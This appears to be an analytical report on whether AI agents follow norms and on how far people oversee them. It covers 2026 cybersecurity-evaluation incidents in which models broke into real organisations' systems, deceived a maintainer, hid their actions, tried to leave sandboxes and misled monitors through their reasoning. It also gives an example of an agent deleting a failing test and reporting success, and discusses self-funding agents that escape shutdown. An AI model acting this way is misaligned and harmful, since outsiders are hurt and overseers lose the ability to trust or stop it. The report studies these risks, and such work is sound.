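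An AI system that can predict what a norm requires may not act on that prediction. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 40 simulated tasks, each with a performance target that an agent could reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version of each task, the instructions demanded the result, and in the other, the only pressure came from the target. Across 12 models, the rate of violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and for nine of them it was between 30% and 50%. When the researchers separately asked the underlying models to judge these actions, the models often recognised them as unethical, so at least in those cases the agents did not break the rules through ignorance.

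Anthropic saw a similar gap in a business simulation, where its model Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to join in.

Leibo and colleagues think that people, like AI models, decide mostly by completing familiar patterns, asking in effect what someone like them does in a situation like this one. If so, the contrast between a model that imitates norms and a person who holds them is less sharp, and a model that always completed the right pattern would follow norms in much the same way as people do. A model could still fail by misjudging its role or situation. For example, an agent acting as a contestant in a hacking competition may do what a contestant should, but cause serious harm if it continues after the competition has ended.

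In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) separate what a machine observably does from the intentions and moral responsibility that people read into it. They note that people have long applied norms such as politeness and reciprocity to computers, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. A model that apologises well may therefore appear to hold a norm, even if that norm has little influence on what it does next. This is one reason to judge whether a model holds a norm by its conduct.

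### What agents did outside their limits in 2026

Most of the serious cases in 2026 came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The testers had asked for a break-in, so the norm at stake was to break into only the practice target and not other people's computers.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic went back through 141,006 of its own test runs. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, in six runs. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The three models involved behaved differently:

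- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It took user data in bulk and deleted a user's account.
- Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security firm's database.
- An internal research model got into an unrelated organisation's systems, recognised that it was real and stopped.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside system and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

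Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how models behave when they can reach real systems, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI's July tests give a more useful rate because AISI deliberately switched internet access on. It also switched off the developers' safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI ran seven models on two cybersecurity challenges, 122 times in all, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

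Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long line of activity by a single agent, so the 19 were not independent events. In the worst case, the agent tried to deceive a volunteer who maintains a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

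Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had left the internet open and the filters off. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people but don't fully explain why they tried to deceive them. AISI attributes the behavior to the difficulty of the task and, in a number of runs, to a faulty prompt that led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. But AISI also reports that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

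In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more incidents, which it considers less serious than the earlier break-ins. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes two of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which never considered them.

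### Indifference, over-pursuit or a missed boundary

These acts have three possible explanations, and each predicts something different. If a system is indifferent to a norm, making the norm clearer will not change its conduct. If it has failed to recognise a boundary, it should stop once it learns where the boundary is. If it is pursuing its assigned goal too hard, the norm should have some effect, but the system would often still put the task first, and would do so less often when it has an acceptable way to quit.

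In July Anthropic favoured the explanation that the models had missed the boundary. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been writing in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. By then it had replayed the incidents by restarting a model partway through the original record, changing one piece of evidence and counting how often the model still went ahead.

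The replays mostly support the explanation that Opus 4.7 missed a boundary. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In unaltered replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than attacking, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The rule about permission therefore influenced Opus 4.7, but the model raised the question of whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

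The case of Mythos 5 is more worrying. In replays, researchers added signs that the internet was real shortly before the model committed to publishing the harmful software. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. The model seemed indifferent to these signs, but when the record included an explicit statement that the system was live and public, it never published the software by that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

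A further test on Mythos 5 points to over-pursuit. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. An indifferent system would have ignored the reminder from the start, and a system that had merely missed the boundary should still have known about it three turns later. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun.

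The models also quit or tried to quit their tasks, which fits over-pursuit better than an intent to break in. The internal research model had begun searching for new targets after its assigned one shut down. In replays where the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing the target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times during the original run, but a fault in the test prevented it.

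The internal model's decision to stop, which Anthropic cited in July as a hopeful sign about newer models, is less reassuring than it first seemed. When researchers replayed the moment when the model had recognised that a company was real, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When they wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, it always backed off. The model could therefore follow the norm against attacking outsiders, but its own reasoning rarely led it to do so.

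This makes "it failed to recognise the boundary" an incomplete explanation, since a system may fail to recognise a boundary because it stands in the way of its goal. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. People also reason this way. Anthropic calls it biased reasoning, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

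Unlike the models in Anthropic's four incidents, the agent in AISI's worst case tried to hide what it had done. When someone publicly challenged the harmful code, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A cover-up makes sense only if the agent expects other people to enforce a rule. This is evidence that the agent wasn't completely indifferent to human norms, though it isn't reassuring. But the agent may have thought it was playing against a scripted opponent, and AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

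No one has found signs that the models in these incidents had private goals. AISI attributes its agents' actions to the task they were given, and Anthropic reports no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Much of this evidence comes from the company that trained the models, and other Claude models did some of the grading. The independent reviews that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, has agreed to carry out for Anthropic will therefore matter. On present evidence, over-pursuit explains most of the incidents, though a missed boundary better explains what Opus 4.7 did. Neither amounts to independence from norms, because in every replayed incident the model acted differently when the rule or the facts were stated clearly enough.

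Anthropic also tested eight models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one, a misconfigured capture-the-flag task could not be solved within its permitted scope, and the researchers counted severely harmful acts, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. In another, the models could not finish ordinary software work without crossing the boundary of the sandbox, the closed environment an agent is supposed to stay in.

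| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave the sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6's rate is higher in the company's own figures. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but committed a severely harmful act in a third of the other runs, so a model can evidently learn one boundary well without learning another. The harmful-act rates are probably higher than an ordinary task would produce, because the AI system running each simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

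A deeper difficulty is that these numbers may not show how the models would treat real people. Mythos 5 committed severe harm only in runs where it had correctly described its surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake. The newer models did so only after correctly describing the environment as a simulation. A model that treats harm as acceptable in a simulation may behave differently once it is sure that it isn't in one, and developers can't ethically let it harm real people to find out. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether a model sabotages safety research in a simulated AI laboratory and whether it can tell such tests from real use.

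Anthropic's replays varied the rule and how real the target seemed, but they did not test whether Mythos 5 acts differently when told that nobody is watching. They varied the audience only when asking the model questions. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. A replay that told the model nobody was watching, and counted how often it went ahead, would show whether its restraint depends on the norm or on the monitor. The model's written reasoning can also mislead monitors. In the original incident, it led one of Anthropic's monitoring systems to conclude that nothing was real, and the system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about half.

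## How far people direct AI systems at work

When an agent's learned norms fail, a person directing it can still correct it or stop it. Most of the evidence on how often people do this comes from the companies that sell the agents, because they hold the records. On that evidence, people still choose most of the goals but decide much less about how the agent does the work, and they give it more freedom as they get used to it.

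### Goals, steps and interruptions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

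In a typical session the user writes about four prompts, and each sets off about ten actions, occasionally more than 100. People who know the subject well delegate more, with about 12 actions per prompt compared with five for novices. On similar tasks, 15% of novices' sessions showed firm evidence of success, such as a passed test, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users of at least intermediate skill. So the user's understanding of the problem still seems to matter.

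By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can choose to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But it acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions anyway.

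Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. Some human direction therefore happens only because the developer trained the agent to ask for it. Training that penalises unnecessary questions, as Mythos 5's did, could reduce human direction without any user deciding to direct the agent less.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Models could probably have worked alone for longer. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a later METR figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures measure how long the tasks would take a person, though,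 and a model may finish them much faster.

Anthropic also looked beyond Claude Code, sampling nearly a million tool calls made by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as a database or an email account. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, so people were less involved where the work was harder to check.

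The true shares are probably lower. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but almost never missed any that was visible in the record. A customer might still review the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. A larger gap in the evidence is that the study of 400,000 sessions left out non-interactive use, in which an agent runs without anyone conversing with it. Anthropic calls this "a substantial share of activity", and people probably direct it least.

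### What outside researchers have found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It describes autonomy by the user's role, which is operator at level 1, collaborator at level 2, consultant at level 3, approver at level 4 and observer at level 5. The project's website places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. It places business agents at levels 1 to 2 while they are being designed and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use.

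Interviews with businesses suggest closer supervision. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* reports that researchers at universities, IBM and an Italian bank surveyed 306 practitioners, conducted 20 detailed interviews, and found that successful teams relied on simple workflows and a lot of human oversight. This is compatible with the findings of Staufer and colleagues, because they recorded what a product could do in its most capable configuration, and a cautious firm can restrict the product it buys.

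Outsiders cannot easily find out which firms restrict their agents. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when asked to correct their entries.

### Two companies' measures of their own research

AI companies use their agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so their research departments may show where other workplaces are heading. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

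OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents successfully completed for its researchers over the previous six months. The agents completed the rest, a large minority, without intervention. The company grouped tasks by how long each would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. The measure leaves out failed tasks and those with an uncertain outcome, and it counts a small correction the same as an intervention that saved the task.

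According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Very little of the text that the agents produced was high-level planning, but this is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the project's code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in the same month, presents a different measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated its research and development work on a six-point scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where no human is. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At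 AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work reached AL5. "Led" is a strong word here, because a person still chooses the task and can stop it. The freight company's coding agent would have led the overnight repair in this sense. Still, the increase is very large for six months, and it shows how quickly people can hand over the work of carrying out a task while keeping control of how it starts and ends.

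The two companies' figures can't be compared directly. If a researcher stepped in once during a task, OpenAI could count an intervention while Anthropic could count the task as "led" by Claude. Each company also designed its own measure and applied it to records that outsiders can't see. METR has since provided a partial check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR also thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted much of the report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

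### In charge on paper

A person can have full authority over an AI system but little effect on what it does. Her oversight is effective if she would notice a serious mistake in time and could still change the outcome. Otherwise it is nominal, even if her name is on the approval form.

Human oversight can become nominal when AI systems do more work than people can review. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring program checked every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked a little over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second program read the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reached a person.

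Human supervision extends beyond those 50 cases, because engineers also see what their own agents produce. But nobody could read the remaining cases, so what people learn from the monitoring depends on whether the monitors pick the right ones. The Mythos 5 incident showed that they don't always do so.

The problem remains when people review the finished work instead of the steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. A reviewer with a growing queue can hold everyone up or read less carefully, and her colleagues will complain only about the delay.

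Speed also makes agents hard to direct, because an agent can open a file, change it and run a program before the user has finished reading its first message. She could insist on approving each action, but if she has to do so 200 times in an afternoon, she will probably stop reading what she approves. Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require human approval of every action, and says that oversight should put people in a position to intervene when it matters. This is sensible for work that someone can undo, but less reassuring for an email that has already gone to a customer. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions.

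Supervisors also depend on what the system tells them. Suppose the freight company's engineer reads in her agent's summary that the invoicing fault is fixed and all the tests pass. This is true only because the agent deleted the test that kept failing. She approves the change. Formally, she has directed the whole repair, but she never learned about the one decision she would have reversed.

Ordinary use involves a milder form of this dependence. When Claude Code stops by itself, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). The user makes the decision, and a classifier might well label it as hers, but the agent wrote the options. A user who knows the subject can reject them all and propose another, but a novice may be unable to tell that a better option is missing.

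### Systems that are hard to remove

A supervisor who notices a problem may be unable to switch the system off, because the organisation can no longer do the work without it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The argument is that AI systems exercise the kind of power that institutions do, because they screen job applicants, decide on loans and direct flows of information with little human involvement. The paper does not claim that these systems are conscious or should be legal persons. Regulation often arrives after design choices have had wide effects that are difficult to undo by law.

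A single organisation can also come to depend on an AI system that it is free to remove. A bank that uses a model to assess loans may at first keep the loan officers who used to do it. After a few years, some have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the bank has redesigned its forms and deadlines around a model that responds in seconds. The manager can still legally remove the model, but doing so would mean closing the loan department for months, so in practice she will tolerate many problems with it.

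OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help its researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Nobody lost control of anything, and the staff involved moved on to other improvements. But if the agents became unavailable, the researchers would have fewer colleagues to ask for help.

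OpenAI also showed that it could still halt work on its AI systems. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. In August it restricted work on its most capable model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI could cut back work on one model quickly, partly because it had others to work on. Giving up AI systems altogether would be much harder for an organisation.

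Dependence may not make the system itself an actor, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest it does. A firm can depend completely on its payroll software without the software having any power over it. The power may belong to the vendor, who can raise the price or change the product. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A dissatisfied customer can switch between them, but this gives her little protection against a change that all three companies make.

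### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar concern to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever disobeyed or tried to seize power.

Their argument begins with why institutions serve people. One reason is that people openly steer them when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that institutions can't run without people. An economy needs workers, and their wages give them money to spend on what they want. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people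 to staff its security service, and its rulers have to worry about a coup.

Culture depends on people because ideas and customs have always needed human followers to spread. An idea that ruined the communities that adopted it therefore tended to disappear with them. This was never very good protection, but it limited the harm to some extent.

Firms would no longer need people if AI systems could do the same work. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, run it all night and avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with human staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. They also expect employers and workers to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement more likely. As this continues, strikes and boycotts have less effect, because workers have less to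 withhold and consumers have less to spend. AI systems would also create and pass on more of the culture, so a harmful idea could keep spreading even after it had ruined its human followers.

The changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and friendlier laws make them richer. A state that depends less on its citizens has less reason to protect their wages. Citizens who get their news and companionship from AI systems may find it harder to organise against any of this. Each institution that people might use to correct the others would be changing too.

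Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less say in where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run activities can pay more for the same resources.

### A state that lives on AI profits

One example is a state that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits instead of its citizens' labour, which would change its incentives. Suppose a country produces 1,000 billion a year, with 60% going to wages and the rest to profits, and its government taxes both at 30%. AI then doubles output but replaces most workers, so wages fall to 10% of the new total.

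| Billions a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 120 | 540 |
| Total revenue | 300 | 600 |

The government's revenue has doubled, but the government now has much less to gain from helping workers. Suppose a training programme would cost 15 billion a year and raise all wages by 10%. Before the change, it would have added 60 billion to wages and 18 billion to tax revenue, so it would have paid for itself. After the change, it would add 20 billion to wages and only 6 billion to revenue, so the government would lose 9 billion a year.

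Bargaining power also shifts from workers to companies. If workers emigrated or went on strike and total wages fell by a tenth, the old government would have lost 6% of its revenue, and probably more, because profits would have fallen too. The new government would lose 1%. But if the companies moved a tenth of their profits abroad, the new government would lose 9%, compared with 4% for the old one. When the companies ask for cheap electricity or farmland to build on, the new government has good reason to listen to them rather than to the farm workers.

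Voters could still remove the government in elections, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. It would have even less if AI systems also did the work of police officers and soldiers, who can make a hated law hard to enforce by refusing to carry it out.

Every AI system in this example could have an owner who pays its bills, directs its work and answers for it in court. All five ties would hold. The workers lose influence because the systems do what their owners want, which is to produce more with fewer people. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough. Thompson's case for trade weakens once a superintelligence no longer needs people's work, whereas in this example human employers and governments stop needing it.

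### Objections to the argument

One reason to doubt that AI will displace human workers is that labour's share of American output stayed near 60% through electrification and the arrival of computers, and new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum to do, while an AI system may be able to choose the sum as well as do it.

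That reply depends on a prediction about AI. In early 2026, users of Claude Code still made most of the planning decisions, and those who understood their subject got better results, as one would expect if AI were still adding to human skill. The rapid rise in the work that Claude leads at Anthropic is evidence against this, but it comes from one company in an industry that is unusually good at automating its own work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will take decades, people will have longer to respond, but that would not refute an argument about what happens once AI has replaced most labour.

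A second objection is that people would notice and share out the gains. In the invented country, workers' take-home pay falls by 280 billion, from 420 billion to 140 billion, while government revenue rises by 300 billion. The government could replace all the lost pay and have 20 billion left over. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution might keep people prosperous. They worry that people would then live on payments from a government that no longer gained anything by making them, and would have little to withhold from it if the payments stopped.

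Norway's experience suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable. The country has earned a large part of its public revenue from oil for decades and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, serve in its army and pay income tax. Strong institutions may therefore be able to survive a change in where the state gets its money, at least while the state needs its people for other things.

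The most serious difficulty is the step from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners and the officials who command the systems remain powerful, perhaps more so than anyone before them. That would be terrible for everyone else, but humans would still be in control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would push owners to hand their decisions over to AI too, because a firm that waits for human judgement will lose to one that doesn't, and because AI labour will become too fast and complex for anyone to supervise.

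This argument is more convincing for a firm with many rivals than for a monopoly or a government, which is under less pressure to act quickly. It also depends on whether the owners' oversight is effective or nominal. An owner who reads summaries her AI systems write and chooses among plans they propose could keep every legal right to command them while deciding less each year. Current measures would not reliably detect this, because they record who made a decision but not whether that person could have made a different one.

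## Whether an AI agent can pay for its own operation

An owner can shut down an AI agent by no longer paying for it, because the model vendor and the cloud company will eventually cut it off. But if the agent could earn enough to pay those companies itself, it would keep running even if the owner lost interest, went bankrupt or died. Nobody has yet documented an agent that supported itself this way for long, but agents can do much more paid work than they could in late 2025.

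### From sponsored tool to self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that can plan, decide and act online without ongoing human participation. The definition has four parts:

- Operational independence means that the agent can use tools, run programs and deal with online services while nobody oversees it in real time.
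- Resource autonomy means that it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence means that it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability means that it can change its strategies and tools as conditions change.

Many commercial agents already have a good deal of operational independence, which is close to what this report calls autonomy in a task. Resource autonomy concerns money. The word "fixed" matters in its definition because an agent with a thousand customers would still depend on people, but no single customer could stop it by refusing to pay.

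Qu and colleagues expect agents to acquire these properties in stages, and they describe four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing power that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its passwords |
| 2 | Hold its own funds and cover its own costs | The hosting company shuts down the machine or account, whatever the agent's balance |
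| 3 | Buy new computing power and set up copies of itself | People remove copies faster than the agent makes them |
| 4 | Also revise its own strategies and code when platforms or markets change | No single organisation can do it alone |

The freight company's coding agent is at level 1. An agent at level 2 would be independent only financially, since somebody would still own the machine it ran on.

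Qu and colleagues assume that even a level 4 agent pursues a goal its developer wrote, such as earning steady revenue, and changes only its methods. A self-sovereign agent could therefore escape everyone's control while still doing what a human once told it to do. That makes it quite different from the rival with its own goals that the independence assumption describes.

Qu and colleagues argue that developers may have a financial reason to build an agent they could not switch off, because platforms can always threaten a developer's income by suspending accounts or changing their rules, and an agent that depends less on any one platform may be a better investment. Other people might release such an agent as an experiment, much as Bitcoin's inventor released Bitcoin.

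The developer's interest also affects who gets the money. In one arrangement, the agent and all its copies share a wallet with the developer, who can halt them by emptying it. In another, each copy keeps a private balance and passes on part of any surplus, like a tax. In a third, each copy keeps everything. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. The tax arrangement seems the most worrying because it gives a developer a commercial reason to build an agent she can't stop by withholding funds.

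### The break-even condition

An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue, and C_inf is the cost of running the language model (inference). C_tool covers outside tools and services, C_cloud covers rented computers and storage, and C_tx covers transaction fees. C_retry is the cost of failures and second attempts.

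Qu and colleagues cite two figures that fit this formula, though they don't combine them. The developer of MiniMax M2.5 reports that the model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 for a full week. A builder named Benavides wrote on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. An agent with both that cost and that income would have made about $32.

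These two figures are weak evidence that an agent can pay for its own operation. They come from different systems, and some agents use far more computing power than the cheapest ones. Benavides reported his own income, and people whose agents earned nothing have less reason to write about it on LinkedIn. The condition also concerns expected revenue, and one good week doesn't show what the agent would earn in the next. At roughly ten cents a post, it would have had to keep publishing at a very high rate on a platform that could remove the posts or stop paying for them.

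The $168 figure also omits most of the formula. Renting a server for $5 a day would cost $35 a week, which is more than the supposed profit, and the agent would still have to pay for tools, fees and failed attempts. The figure doesn't include Benavides's work building the agent either.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that fully self-sovereign agents don't yet exist and that researchers lack good tests that measure revenue and cost together. But they argue that an agent could support itself with one narrow line of work that pays, using savings to cover its costs when it isn't earning. That is reasonable, and it makes evidence from particular kinds of work more useful than a general estimate of profitability.

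### What an agent could earn as a freelancer

In the simple case of freelance work, an agent can pay for its own operation if it earns more per attempted job than it spends. If clients accept a share p of its attempts and pay w for each accepted job, its expected income is p × w per attempt. At a 2.5% success rate, a $100 job yields an average of $2.50 per attempt, so the agent has to spend less than $2.50 per attempt on average, including the 39 out of 40 that fail.

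The 2.5% comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the original brief and files, and three human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if a majority thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

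In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Other agents delivered corrupt files, or 8 seconds of video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, and Manus completed $1,720 worth, or about $7 per attempt. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives a spending limit of $30 per project for the original tests. An agent that completed as much work as Manus would have lost money if it spent an average of $7.50 per project, a quarter of that limit.

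The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent less than a year before. Part of the increase comes from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises the work before delivery. The table compares the expected income per attempt at two prices with the most the testers allowed each system to spend.

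| System | Success rate | Income per attempt at $100 | Income per attempt at $200 | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $2.50 | $5.00 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $6.30 | $12.60 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $8.30 | $16.60 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $15.80 | $31.60 | $150 |

The testers set the spending limits high enough that the agents would seldom reach them, so actual spending was lower. Whether Fable 5 would have made a profit depends on how much it actually spent and which projects it completed. The average project was worth about $600, so if Fable 5's successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, it would have earned about $95 per attempt. If its successes were worth only about half the average, as Manus's were, it would have earned about $45. The testers also lent each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where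 a task required it, a powerful graphics processor, which an agent covering its own expenses would have to rent.

A freelance agent could plausibly come close to breaking even on some kinds of work, which was not true in October 2025. It would do better if it took only jobs it was good at, such as separating a singer's voice from the backing track or building a simple chart for a website.

To pay for its own operation, an agent has to know when its work is good enough, and current agents are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge accepted was unacceptable by the human evaluators' standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It faked the picture with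 an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An agent that sent clients a lot of work like this would soon get bad reviews and probably lose its account.

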